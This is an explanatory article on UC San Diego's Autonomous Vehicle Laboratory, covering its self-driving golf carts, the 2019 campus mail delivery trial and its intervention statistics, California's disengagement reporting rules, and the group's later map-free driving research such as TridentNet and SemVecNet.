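# Henrik Christensen's Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory and self-driving research at UC San Diego

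## The laboratory, its golf carts and their first driving software

The Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory (AVL) is a research group at the University of California, San Diego, that turns electric golf carts into self-driving vehicles and tests them on campus roads and walkways. It is part of the university's Contextual Robotics Institute and first used the carts to carry mail. The group studies micro-mobility, the movement of people or goods over distances of up to about five miles. Speeds on these trips are low, but the carts share their space with pedestrians, cyclists, scooters and delivery vans, few of which move as predictably as cars on a highway.

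Henrik Christensen, a roboticist trained at Aalborg University in Denmark, leads the group. He left the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2016 to direct UC San Diego's Contextual Robotics Institute (Patringenaru, 2016, *UC San Diego Hires Top Robotics Expert to Lead Contextual Robotics Institute*). He is also the main author of the US National Robotics Roadmap, a strategy document for policymakers, and has co-founded six companies.

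### How the project began

Christensen announced the project on October 27, 2017, at a robotics forum on campus. Under UC San Diego's published plan, two self-driving carts with back-up drivers would start carrying mail in January 2018, stopping at 13 drop points at preset times. Christensen's start-up research funding covered the initial $150,000 cost. After mail delivery, he had in mind a shuttle between the Birch Aquarium and its parking lot, and later a service from the trolley stations due to open in 2021. UC San Diego (2017) quoted his long-term vision of "a campus where we have no manually driven cars" in a news release a few days after the forum.

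Work began in early 2018. *Autonomous vehicles for micro-mobility* (Christensen, Paz and colleagues, 2021), the group's fullest account of the work, gives four motives. The group wanted a vehicle that could operate among many pedestrians, and one that did not rely on dense, detailed maps. It also wanted design strategies for "truly robust systems" and a setting in which to train young engineers. Its early carts, however, needed a dense map made in advance to find their way, because the open-source software the group adopted required one.

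### The case for mail and for short trips

Before the launch, Christensen told The UCSD Guardian, the student newspaper, that he was starting with mail because nobody minds if it arrives ten minutes late, whereas students do mind being ten minutes late for class. Mail rounds are also repetitive, which suits a robot. He gave two more reasons in a February 2024 lecture at the University of Notre Dame, transcribed in ThinkND's *Ten Years Hence Artificial Intelligence Promise and Peril, Part 2*. Delivering mail is a clear test, because researchers cannot call the day a success if the cart only got most of the way. It also does the university a favour, which makes the university more willing to help the team, for example by giving it free parking.

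Christensen argues for short trips on the grounds that they are the most common. He told the Notre Dame audience that 60% of trips in the United States are up to five miles, 25% are medium-distance and 15% are long, according to The Observer's *UCSD professor speaks on autonomous vehicles for micro-mobility* (2024). Long trips would make up a much larger share of miles driven.

In the lecture, Christensen put the campus's daily population at about 80,000 and compared it to a small city. It had the advantage of its own police chief, whom he could ask for permission to run unusual tests. He called highway driving easy compared with driving on campus, since all the traffic on a highway goes one way, while students on foot change direction when they remember a class. He reasoned that if the carts could avoid those students, they could operate almost anywhere.

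The obstacles Christensen described were mostly failures to understand people. Two cyclists at an intersection waved the cart through, but the software could not recognise the gesture. When a road worker's instruction to go slowly conflicted with a stop sign, the software had no way to decide which to obey. The cameras also had to pick out pedestrians while facing directly into the late-afternoon sun. Forecasting was the hardest problem. A pedestrian may take up to 12 seconds to walk through an intersection, so the software needs to predict 12 seconds ahead, and Christensen said it could manage six. The project's initial goal in 2017 had been to predict pedestrians' movements five seconds ahead, which the group had met if the two figures are comparable.

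### The carts

The 2017 plan named Polaris Ranger carts, but the group ended up with two GEM e6 vehicles, which are six-seat electric golf carts. It chose them because the university already ran more than 25 GEM vehicles, so its mechanics knew how to service them. Christensen told the Notre Dame audience that people had since offered him much nicer cars, but he did not want one because he can clamp equipment to the roof of a golf cart without hesitation.

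AutonomousStuff, an Illinois company, fitted the carts with drive-by-wire systems, which let a computer operate the controls electronically. The computer sends a steering-wheel angle, the speed at which the wheel should turn, and values for the accelerator and brake. The system sends back the cart's speed, the state of each control and whether automatic driving is switched on.

By mid-2019 each cart carried six cameras, 16 ultrasonic sensors, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, and one LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses (Paz, Lai and colleagues, *Lessons Learned From Deploying Autonomous Vehicles at UC San Diego*, 2019). The LiDAR, a Velodyne VLP-16, scans a full circle with 16 beams spread from 15 degrees below the horizontal to 15 degrees above it, which gives a fairly coarse view. A desktop-class computer with one graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti,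 did the main processing. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes experiments on a GEM e6 that still had the same models of camera and LiDAR, with two newer graphics cards.

A safety driver, trained to take control at any moment, sat at the wheel on every test. In the AVL carts, the driver could take over by turning the steering wheel, pressing a pedal or hitting an emergency button. Field tests showed that the wheel and pedals were indispensable because many situations required an immediate response.

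### One journey through the software

The group built its software on Autoware, an open-source collection of driving modules that runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS, also open source, is a set of libraries that passes messages between a robot's programs. Baidu's Apollo was the main alternative, but most of the team already knew ROS. The researchers put the modules in separate software containers because some packages needed incompatible versions of the same library and could not otherwise run side by side. Christensen compares the containers to Lego bricks because an engineer can remove one that fails without disabling the whole car.

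To drive from the mail centre to one of the residential colleges, a cart's software must first establish where the cart is. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025), a paper from another group that uses Autoware, explains that satellite positioning is not reliable enough among buildings, which block and reflect the signals. The AVL carts relied instead on a point cloud map, a three-dimensional map made of many LiDAR measurements. Team members had driven the routes beforehand, recorded the scans and merged them into a map that covered about 3.9 miles of road.

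The Normal Distributions Transform (NDT) matches each new scan to that map. It divides the mapped space into small cubes and replaces the points in each cube with a normal distribution, a bell curve in three dimensions, whose centre and spread summarise where the points lie. A flat wall becomes a thin, wide distribution and a lamp post a tall, narrow one. The algorithm starts from a guess at the cart's position and heading, uses it to place the scan in the map, and scores how probable the scanned points are under the distributions around them. It then shifts and rotates the guess until the score stops improving. The result is the cart's pose, its position and orientation in the map. Because the comparison is statistical, the method still works when a few things on the ground have changed.

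A point cloud contains shapes but no traffic rules, so the group drew a second layer by hand, called an HD map. Commercial HD maps mark lanes, signals, kerbs and much else to the centimetre, but the AVL version deliberately included only lane centrelines, stop lines, crosswalks and speed limits. The centrelines form a network. OpenPlanner, a module that comes with Autoware, plans the route by searching this network for the shortest connected path from the cart's pose to the destination.

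OpenPlanner's second half determines how the cart drives along it. It is a finite state machine, meaning that the cart is always in one of a fixed set of states and switches between them when defined conditions are met. In the *Forward* state, the planner raises or lowers the target speed at a constant, comfortable rate until it reaches the road's speed limit. In *Follow*, it matches the speed of a vehicle ahead. *StopSign* brings the cart to rest at a stop line, and *StopSignWait* holds it there.

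The delicate part is when to leave *Forward*. Christensen and colleagues rewrote this logic because OpenPlanner assumed flat roads, and their campus has steep hills. They made a series of full stops on slopes and on the level and computed an average braking deceleration, *a*. The distance needed to slow from the current speed *v* to a desired speed *v*f is then

d = |*v*f² − *v*²| / 2*a*

The planner compares *d* with the distance left to the stop line or the vehicle ahead, measured along the route because a straight line would cut across the bends. It changes state as soon as *d* exceeds that distance. At its top speed of 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, a cart slowing at 2 metres per second squared (a round number for illustration, not the group's measurement) needs 11.2² / (2 × 2), or about 31 metres, to stop completely. At half that speed it needs about 8 metres. If the cart is closing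 from top speed on a vehicle doing 10 mph, *v*f is 4.5 metres per second and the distance is about 26 metres.

From then on, the planner keeps recalculating the deceleration from the remaining distance. If the example cart is still going 10 metres per second with 20 metres left because of a downhill stretch, the required deceleration rises from 2 to 2.5 metres per second squared. Christensen and colleagues reported that the method worked well even on steep inclines with extra passengers.

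The cart waited three seconds at stop lines. Both the 2019 and the 2021 papers state that the law requires this, while Christensen said in the Notre Dame lecture that it requires two. Section 22450 of the Vehicle Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires drivers to stop at the limit line but sets no duration, and the law firm Shouse Law states that California has no three-second rule. The three seconds were probably the group's own setting. Californians rarely stop for that long, Christensen said, and other drivers made rude gestures at the cart until the team hung a streamer on the back that warned of an experimental vehicle and erratic driving.

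The planner's output is a string of points along the road, each with a target speed. An algorithm called Pure Pursuit turns the points into steering. It picks the point on the path that lies a set "lookahead" distance *l* from the cart's rear axle and finds the circular arc that would carry the cart there. If the point lies a distance *x* to one side of the cart's centreline, the arc has a radius

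R = *l*² / 2*x*

If the lookahead is 6 metres and the target point is half a metre to the left, the cart should follow a circle with a radius of 36 metres; if the point is 2 metres to the left, the radius shrinks to 9 metres. The lookahead needs tuning by hand, because too short a distance makes the steering oscillate and too long a one makes the cart slow to correct errors. The software converts the radius into a tyre angle using a simplified model with one wheel at the front and one at the back, like a bicycle, then uses the gearing of the steering rack to convert that into a steering wheel angle. The group also limited how fast the steering wheel could turn as the cart sped up. At walking pace it could turn at nearly its full rate, at half of top speed it could turn at a little over half that rate, and close to 25 mph it could barely move.

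Speed is the task of two proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, one for the accelerator and one for the brake, because the cart does not gain and lose speed in the same way. Each works on the error *e*, the gap between target and actual speed, and adds up three terms:

u = *K*p·*e* + *K*i·∫*e* d*t* + *K*d·d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. The three constants come from testing.

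The second term can be dangerous in a cart with a safety driver. If the driver holds the cart at a standstill while the software's target speed is still 20 mph, the accumulated error grows, and the cart could lurch forward at full throttle when the driver hands back control. Engineers call this problem windup. Christensen and colleagues guarded against it by capping the accumulated sum and clearing it when the cart was almost stationary. They also had the planner reset its target to the cart's actual speed whenever the driver took over.

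### What the first version could not do

Pure Pursuit is a geometric method that ignores the forces on a cornering vehicle. Paz and colleagues reported that the cart sometimes "shot off the path" on sharp corners at relatively high speed. They studied another steering method based on a kinematic model, which describes the vehicle's motion in more detail, and found it no better at low speeds. At high speeds, both methods overshot lane boundaries. They proposed using model predictive control, which plans several moves ahead and picks the sequence with the smallest total of path error, heading error, speed error and abrupt control changes. As of July 2019, they had not yet tried it on the carts.

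The version of OpenPlanner that came with Autoware had no crosswalk logic, a more serious gap for a vehicle meant to work among pedestrians. The expected mail route had 22 crosswalks. The group added two states, one that slows the cart on approach and one that stops it until everyone has crossed. The map format tied each crosswalk to a single lane, so a cart travelling in the opposite direction would not register it. The researchers fixed this by linking every crosswalk to all lanes within a certain radius. But by mid-2019 they had tested the crosswalk states only in simulation and had not finished connecting them to the software that detects pedestrians. The rules for taking turns at intersections were at the same stage.

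The first trial version also could not steer around obstacles. The group had experimented with this but had not tested it enough to trust it, so it left the obstacle-avoidance state out of the planner. A cart could slow down and stop behind a badly parked van, but the safety driver then had to drive it around the van. Before the carts began carrying mail in the summer of 2019, the team tested the system on non-public roads for six months, and the university's risk management office trained the safety drivers.

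## The 2019 mail delivery trial

Mail delivery started about a year and a half later than the university had planned. For four months, through the summer of 2019 and into the fall quarter, the group recorded runs from the campus mail centre to two residential colleges, Warren and Sixth. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) used the recordings to work out how often and where the software needed a human to take over.

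### Routes and crew

The data come from one GEM e6, which the group fitted with a ramp and fasteners for mail hampers. It made 24 round trips of 1,903 metres to Warren College and 29 of 1,588 metres to Sixth College. The researchers classed each stretch of the routes as "regular", with marked lanes and clear right-of-way rules, or "dynamic", with no lanes, such as an alley or a pedestrian walkway. Dynamic stretches made up 21.6% of the Warren route, 57.7% of the Sixth College route, and about 40% of the distance over all 53 trips. On paths it shared with pedestrians, the cart kept to 2 metres per second, slightly faster than a brisk walk.

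The same safety driver handled every intervention, while a second team member monitored the system and noted the type of intervention and the weather. *Self-Driving Mail Delivery Begins on Campus*, a UC San Diego news story from November 2019, names Scott Driscoll, the logistics supervisor for student mail, as a safety driver. David Paz, the graduate student who led the software work, rode along to watch for bugs. Every weekday morning Paz took the cart from a parking structure to the mail centre, where he and Driscoll loaded it. The round took about an hour, and Driscoll compared it to an amusement park ride "where you're learning to trust".

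Accounts differ on the scale of the service. The university reported that two carts had been delivering to the colleges since September and would eventually make all 13 planned stops, while NBC 7 San Diego's *UC San Diego Rolls Out Self-Driving Mail Delivery Cars* described the 13 stops as already in service. The published data cover one cart and 53 trips, which is probably only part of the service.

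### Measuring how often the driver took over

A count of interventions means little without the distance or time over which they happened, so a Raspberry Pi computer on the cart kept a timestamped log of the cart's pose, its speed and whether automatic driving was on. The group could then split each trip into stretches driven by the software and by the safety driver. The group calculated distances by adding up the gaps between successive poses.

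The two main measures are simple ratios:

mean distance between interventions = distance driven autonomously / number of interventions

mean time between interventions = time driven autonomously / number of interventions

The group also calculated both ratios using manual distance and manual time as the numerators. These manual figures share a name with the first pair but give the average length of an intervention, in distance and time. In an ideal system, the autonomous figures would be infinite and the manual figures would be zero.

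Over the two quarters, the software drove 89.9 km in 6.9 hours. The first four rows below are averages that Paz and colleagues published, rounded here, and the last two are calculated from those averages.

| | Summer | Fall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous distance between interventions | 414 m | 283 m | 380 m |
| Autonomous time between interventions | 114 s | 84 s | 106 s |
| Manual distance per intervention | 24 m | 19 m | 23 m |
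| Manual time per intervention | 13 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Implied number of interventions | about 175 | about 60 | about 235 |
| Implied autonomous distance | about 73 km | about 17 km | 89.9 km |

The safety driver thus took over about 235 times, or four or five times per round trip. The software drove 94% of the distance (380 of every 403 metres) but only about 90% of the time, because the cart averaged 3.6 metres per second under the software and 1.8 under the human driver. The lower speed is consistent with a driver easing past a parked truck, although an abrupt stop at a crosswalk could also lower the average.

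Despite the 94% autonomy figure, the cart could not have delivered the mail on its own, because the remaining 6% was spread across the trips. If the interventions had fallen at random, fewer than one of the 53 round trips would be expected to pass without any.

In July 2019, Paz and colleagues reported that the vehicle had typically travelled 0.53 km and 2.6 minutes between interventions in earlier tests. The mail cart needed interventions about 40% more often per kilometre. This does not show that the software had become worse, because the researchers did not report the routes or total distance for the earlier tests, and the mail runs included busy walkways and construction sites.

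### Where and why the driver took over

The group also drew what it called intervention maps to show where the system failed, which an average cannot do. It divided the map of the routes into one-metre squares and counted each intervention in the square closest to the cart. It then divided every count by the highest one, giving a scale from 0 to 1, and coloured the squares to match. It also marked the road types and construction sites. The idea was that two teams could compare their vehicles fairly if they matched the mix of roads. One example route in the paper is 2.4% dynamic road, 39.0% regular road and 58.6% freeway.

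Dividing by the highest count does not correct the maps for how often the cart passed each place. Every trip began and ended at the mail centre, so there were more chances for an intervention in a square just outside it than in one beside either college.

Interventions clustered at intersections, on dynamic stretches and around construction. One cluster was on the way to Warren College, where the cart left the main road for a wide walkway with metal bollards across it. The bollards left about 11 cm of clearance on each side, so the safety driver often had to take over, and each such intervention counts the same as one that prevents a crash.

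Christensen and colleagues later reviewed the on-board engineer's notes for cases in which the cart had acted on the software's wrong prediction of what another road user would do. They listed these errors among the primary reasons for interventions but did not publish a count by cause, so the errors' share of the total is unknown. Intersections stood out again, because road users there have to negotiate who goes first.

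Road users often negotiate with gestures, which the software could not read. Two cyclists who settled the right of way with another driver and the cart's safety driver assumed that the safety driver was driving, not just supervising. Removing the safety driver would end that confusion but leave cyclists with nobody in the cart to signal to.

The road worker whose instructions conflicted with a stop sign posed a harder problem. The worker was directing two-way traffic through a single lane, and held up a "SLOW" sign before waving the vehicle through. To comply, the software would have had to plan a new path around the traffic cones, recognise that the worker had authority over traffic, and skip a stop that its map required. Christensen and colleagues considered adding special states for construction to the planner and using machine learning to recognise such scenes, but doubted that this would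 work in situations unlike the training examples.

People honked and made rude gestures when the cart came to a full stop. "In California, we don't stop at stop lines!" Christensen told NBC 7 San Diego. But he said the biggest challenge was people who walked around campus looking down at their phones.

The team sounded more confident in the university's news story. Christensen said the cart could tell whose turn it was at an intersection and "drives just like a regular driver through traffic". Paz said it had been "adapting robustly" to the construction on campus. The intervention maps don't fit either statement well, because they show that intersections and construction sites were among the places where the driver took over most often.

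### The drop in the fall

The average distance between interventions fell by almost a third from summer to fall. The group attributes this to a busier campus, as students were moving in and starting classes. This is plausible, and the cart's average speed between interventions gives it some support, falling from 3.6 metres per second in the summer to 3.4 in the fall.

The trial was not designed to isolate the effect of traffic. The researchers published no pedestrian or car counts to compare with the interventions, and they mention that new software releases also influenced the results. The mix of routes may have changed too, but they did not report how many trips went to each college in each quarter. If a larger share of the fall trips went to Sixth College, with its long dynamic stretches, the cart could have been slower and needed more help even if the campus was no busier.

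The fall figure also comes from only seventeen kilometres of driving, or about ten round trips. If the interventions were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. They probably were not independent, because the same bollards or closed lane could force the driver to take over on trip after trip, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than that calculation suggests.

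An intervention also doesn't show that the cart would have crashed, because a careful safety driver takes over before it's clear whether the cart would have stopped by itself. Using the same driver throughout probably kept the threshold for taking over fairly steady, but it also made the results depend on that driver's caution. A more relaxed driver could have produced a longer average distance between interventions with the same software.

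Some of the group's other proposed measures avoid this problem, including energy use, brake and tyre wear, time per trip, and a frequency analysis of the steering, speed and acceleration. A frequency analysis separates slow changes in a signal from rapid ones. A controller that keeps overcorrecting small errors makes rapid changes more often than a smooth human driver, which wastes energy and wears out parts. The group did not publish such a comparison for the mail cart, but it used the methods on self-driving trucks in a joint project with the trucking company TuSimple. According to the headline of the FreightWaves article that Paz and colleagues cite, the trucks were at least 10% more fuel-efficient than traditional ones.

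### California's disengagement reports

The intervention metrics were partly a response to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which required companies testing self-driving vehicles on public roads to report their disengagements every year. Paz and colleagues objected that most reports did not relate the disengagements to distance or time, so readers could not tell whether a vehicle had disengaged five times in 10 miles or in 10,000. The researchers also cited an estimate by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that self-driving vehicles would need tens to hundreds of years of driving to show that they cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers. Engineers need a way to measure progress before then.

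The objection was only partly fair. The 2024 text of the rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to report each vehicle's monthly autonomous mileage, which is enough to calculate an average distance per disengagement. The 2018 rules already required a yearly mileage summary, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

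The rule did not require reports to include hours of driving. It required the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. The group's own results also lack separate rates, since Paz and colleagues gave the distance on each type of road but only a combined intervention rate.

California has now dropped these disengagement reports. The DMV adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026, and is phasing in some of the provisions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

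Companies must instead report their total mileage and each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report every driverless vehicle that gets stuck in a traffic lane until a person on site or a remote driver moves it, or someone retrieves it. For test vehicles, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The California State Assembly paper defines hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more.

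Probably few of the mail cart's 235 interventions would appear in such a report. The campus speed limit is 25 mph, which rules out the braking category, and taking over at a narrow gap is a precaution. Misjudging a cyclist might count, depending on how broadly a company interprets "malfunction". The DMV and Christensen's group agreed that the old reports were uninformative, but the group wanted more detail about every intervention, while the DMV decided to collect only those that pointed to a system failure.

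The mail data cover 56 miles, which is little compared with what the new rules require. A company must log 10,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit for driverless testing of low-speed vehicles, a class that the DMV says often serves campuses.

### Driverless services since then

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the Assembly paper. By September 2025 it was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

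These figures show how far driverless transport has come, but they cannot be compared directly with the mail cart's 380 metres. A robotaxi without a safety driver has no interventions of the kind the group counted. The nearest equivalent is a car that stops in traffic and needs rescuing, which is much rarer and more serious than a safety driver taking the wheel as a precaution. Robotaxis also do not travel 40% of their distance in alleys and on walkways, as the mail cart did.

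Construction still causes trouble even for Waymo, the most experienced operator. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department said the vehicles posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Driving through a construction zone is a different failure from missing a worker's wave, but in both cases the software has to notice that temporary instructions have replaced the usual rules.

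### The mail service after 2019

It is hard to establish how long the carts kept delivering mail. *Research Projects*, a page by UC San Diego's Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory, mentions only the missions of summer 2019 and lists benchmarking among the group's previous projects. However, UC San Diego's *Self-driving vehicles for delivery and micro-transit*, published in August 2023, said self-driving mail carts had become "a common sight" on campus since their debut. It also announced that the next project, planned for that fall, was three-wheeled scooters that would drive themselves to wherever commuters needed them.

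This is the latest dated description of the mail carts as a working service. It is promotional and does not give the number of trips or mention whether a safety driver was still on board. By April 2026, according to the laboratory's *Our Team* page, the group's golf cart work was called AGILE, a project to build driving software for the campus. The page mentioned mail delivery only in the entries for former members, including Paz, who had moved to Bosch. The service has probably ended, although no announcement has surfaced. Nor is there any known evidence that the carts ever delivered mail without a safety driver.

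## Driving with fewer hand-made maps

The mail carts depended on a point cloud map and a hand-drawn HD map. Both took a lot of work to make and went out of date whenever the campus changed. From 2020 on, the group tried to replace them with maps that software could produce from camera and LiDAR data.

### The cost of a campus map

In 2019, Paz and colleagues needed about 28 hours of computing to build the 3.9-mile point cloud map. They ran the job on a central processor because graphics cards, though much faster, ran out of memory on large maps. Christensen and colleagues spent a week drawing and checking the HD map, even though it was simplified.

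The point cloud map was also close to the largest that the carts' software could handle. The team thinned it from 2.8 GB to 530 MB by merging the points in each 30 cm cube. In tests, localization slowed with large maps, and with maps of 1 GB or more it crashed or lagged until it lost the cart's position. Paz and colleagues write that the slowdown began at "500GB", which must be a misprint for 500 MB because 500 GB is far above the size that caused crashes. At the thinned map's density, a map of just over seven miles of road would reach 1 GB.

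The team suggested switching between smaller maps, but that would not have helped with construction. A construction fence shifted one mail route where it crossed a large walkway. On another route, a three-way intersection became a roundabout, and the cart could not have driven through it until someone redrew the map. Such changes can also remove features the cart needs for scan matching. Christensen and colleagues came to believe HD maps are "unsustainable at scale". They wanted to keep only a coarse street map and have the vehicle work out the details as it drove.

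### Labelling the road automatically

The group first worked on automating the hand labelling of maps. In *Probabilistic Semantic Mapping for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications*, Paz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a semantic map, a top-down grid of 20 cm cells. Their software labelled each cell as road, crosswalk, lane marking, sidewalk or vegetation.

A neural network first labels every pixel in an image from the cart's front left camera. The researchers trained it on 18,000 street images from Mapillary, a public dataset, and used no campus images. A camera image contains no distances, so the software projects the part of the point cloud map around the cart into the image. Each point gets the label of the nearest pixel. The software then drops the labelled points straight down onto the grid.

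The researchers tried two ways of doing this without the point cloud map. Live scans from the 16-beam LiDAR left too many gaps at a distance, especially when the cart drove faster. Projecting the image onto flat ground left no gaps but distorted the map on hills and at intersections.

As the cart moves, a cell collects labels from many images, and some of them conflict. The software combines them with Bayes' rule:

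P(*S* | all labels) = P(*z* | *S*) × P(*S* | earlier labels) / *Z*

Here *S* is the cell's true class, *z* is the newest label, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers took P(*z* | *S*) from the network's confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gave each label to each true class on 2,000 other Mapillary images.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network labels real lane markings correctly 60% of the time and as road the other 40%. It labels real road correctly 98% of the time and as lane marking the other 2%. A cell starts out equally likely to be either, and the network labels it "road", "lane marking" and "road" in three images. After the first label, the products are 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 for road and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 for lane marking. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 71% and 29%.

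| Invented example | Road | Lane marking |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After "road" | 71% | 29% |
| After "lane marking" | 8% | 92% |
| After "road" | 17% | 83% |

Two of the cell's three labels were "road", but the software classifies it as lane marking because this network often misses paint and rarely reports paint that isn't there. If the software treated every label as right 80% of the time, the same three labels would give the cell an 80% probability of being road.

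Paz and colleagues compared these two approaches on 1.1 km of campus, using a hand-made HD map as the correct answer. For each class, they measured overlap, the number of cells that both maps assign to the class divided by the number that at least one does. They also reported pixel accuracy for each class, which normally means the share of its true cells that the software labelled correctly.

| | Same error rate for every class | Measured error rates |
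|---|---|---|
| Road, overlap | 0.715 | 0.671 |
| Crosswalk, overlap | 0.537 | 0.605 |
| Lane marking, overlap | 0.135 | 0.301 |
| Road, accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| Crosswalk, accuracy | 58% | 70% |
| Lane marking, accuracy | 18% | 65% |

Using the measured error rates more than doubled the overlap for lane markings but reduced it somewhat for roads, probably because a stray "lane marking" label now counts for more, so some real road cells switch class. If accuracy has its usual meaning, the figures also imply that the new method found much more of the paint, but that only about 35% of the cells labelled as lane marking were correct under either approach. Overlap is a harsh measure for thin lines, however, since a painted line is usually narrower than one cell and a small shift can eliminate the overlap.

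White paint reflects laser light strongly, so the researchers also tried using the brightness of the LiDAR returns. This raised the lane-marking overlap of the simpler approach from 0.135 to 0.163 but did not improve the better one.

### TridentNet: from labels to a path

A grid of labels shows where the road is, but not which way to drive along it. The mail carts got that direction from hand-drawn centrelines. *TridentNet* (Paz, Zhang and Christensen, 2021) replaced the centrelines with a neural network that draws the next 30 metres of the path.

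The network takes two inputs. One is a picture of the planned route from OpenStreetMap, a free street map made largely by volunteers. OpenStreetMap shows roads and how they connect, but not the exact position of each lane. The other input is an 80-metre square of the semantic map, centred on the cart. The network outputs a row of waypoints for the existing steering software to follow. Some earlier networks produced steering commands directly, which tied them to one vehicle and one arrangement of cameras.

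At an intersection, a left turn, a right turn and straight on may all be possible, and a network that averages them could aim at the kerb. TridentNet therefore uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which sorts paths into a fixed number of modes. The researchers chose 12, on the reasoning that this allowed two for each of six kinds of driving, such as left turns, U-turns and curved roads. They trained the network to minimise this loss:

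L = −E_q[log p(*y* | *m*, *z*)] + KL[q(*z* | *m*, *y*) ‖ p(*z* | *m*)] + (1/*H*) Σ‖*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ‖²

Here *m* stands for the two map inputs, *y* for the path a human driver took, *ŷ* for the predicted path, *z* for the mode and *H* for the number of waypoints. During training, a helper network, *q*, receives the maps and the driver's path and estimates the path's mode. The first term is large if the main network assigns the driver's path a low probability under that mode. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It trains the main network to favour the same mode as the helper using only the maps, because the driver's path isn't available on a real trip. The third term is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual waypoints. Once trained, the network picks the most probable mode and produces one path.

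The group collected the data on campus in the summer of 2020 with a person driving. It tested one version with 10 waypoints spaced 3 metres apart and another with 15 spaced 2 metres apart. The table also includes the successor, *TridentNetV2*, which Paz, Xiang and colleagues (2022) tested on the same data as the 10-waypoint version.

| | TridentNet, 10 points | TridentNet, 15 points | TridentNetV2, 10 points |
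|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, whole path | 1.06 m | 2.34 m | 0.97 m |
| Average error, first half | 0.34 m | 0.75 m | 0.35 m |
| Average error, last point | 2.45 m | 6.13 m | 2.32 m |
| Average of each path's largest error | 2.49 m | 6.18 m | 2.39 m |
| Paths entirely on the road | 84.9% | not reported | 91.5% |

The 15-point version did worse because the network generates waypoints one after another, so errors build up over more steps. The first half of the path matters most, since the cart would normally get a new path before finishing the old one. An error of a third of a metre in that half may be tolerable on an open road, but not between the bollards on the Warren College route.

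TridentNet eliminated the hand-drawn lanes but still needed a point cloud map. The group had used one to make the semantic map during an earlier drive, and the software had to locate the cart precisely to cut the right square out of the semantic map. If a construction crew built a roundabout, both maps would be wrong until someone drove the route again. Driving it again would still be much less work than redrawing lanes by hand.

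TridentNetV2 replaced the picture of the route with a list of 40 points, 20 behind the cart and 20 ahead, some of them marked as stop signs or traffic lights. This cut the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, by 31%. The new version also took the cart's heading from the direction of the street in OpenStreetMap, which fixed a common cause of failure. The first version had used an inertial sensor to work out the heading, and small errors accumulated until the predicted path left the road.

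Adding pedestrian crossings to the list raised the average error to 1.13 metres. Paz and colleagues suspect this happened because crossings also occur on straight stretches, where they could wrongly signal an intersection to the network. On a separate set of intersection scenes, the successor reduced the average error from 1.79 to 1.51 metres. About one path in ten in those scenes still had at least one point on a sidewalk or in vegetation.

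### Finding lane centres in camera images

The group next tried to find centrelines directly in camera images, which required many more labelled examples than it could draw. In *Occlusion-Aware 2D and 3D Centerline Detection for Urban Driving*, Paz, Ranganatha and colleagues (2023) derived these from Argoverse 2, a public collection of driving data from six US cities that includes HD maps. Their software projected the mapped lanes into the images, producing 942,161 labelled frames without anyone having to draw new labels. The Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory's *Datasets* page lists a collection of the same size called AVBreadcrumbs.

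Automatic labels have a flaw, because the projection puts a centreline in the image even if a bus is hiding that part of the road. A network trained on such labels learns to draw lanes across buses and buildings. The researchers therefore calculated the hidden share of each line:

*R* = hidden points / all points

They dropped the line from the training data if *R* reached a chosen threshold. A line with 9 of its 20 points behind parked cars has an *R* of 0.45, so a threshold of 0.4 would remove it but 0.6 would keep it. The threshold of 0.4 gave the best scores, but the results of higher thresholds looked better in crowded scenes, where a network must learn to infer partly hidden lanes. A higher threshold also leaves more of the difficult lines in the test, so comparing the scores is not fair.

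At a strict threshold of 0.2, the version that found the most centrelines had a recall of 0.41, so it missed more than half of them. About 60% of its predictions were correct. The researchers had removed the lines inside intersections because the images often did not show where each lane led. On campus images, the network marked centrelines well in the picture but had trouble placing them in three dimensions, because the cart's cameras were in different positions from those in the training data.

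### Maps from live sensors

The camera problem also affects other groups' networks. MapTRv2, a leading model for drawing map lines from camera images, scored 61.5 on nuScenes, the public dataset it had trained on, and 0 on Argoverse 2. In *SemVecNet*, Ranganatha, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that such models memorise where the cameras sit. They added the 2020 semantic map as an intermediate step, so the part of the system that draws lines never receives a camera image.

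SemVecNet uses live LiDAR scans instead of a prebuilt point cloud map. A single scan has gaps, but the software adds each new scan to a labelled grid as the vehicle moves. A second network turns this grid into lines for road boundaries, lane dividers, centrelines and crosswalks. The semantic mapping runs more than ten times a second.

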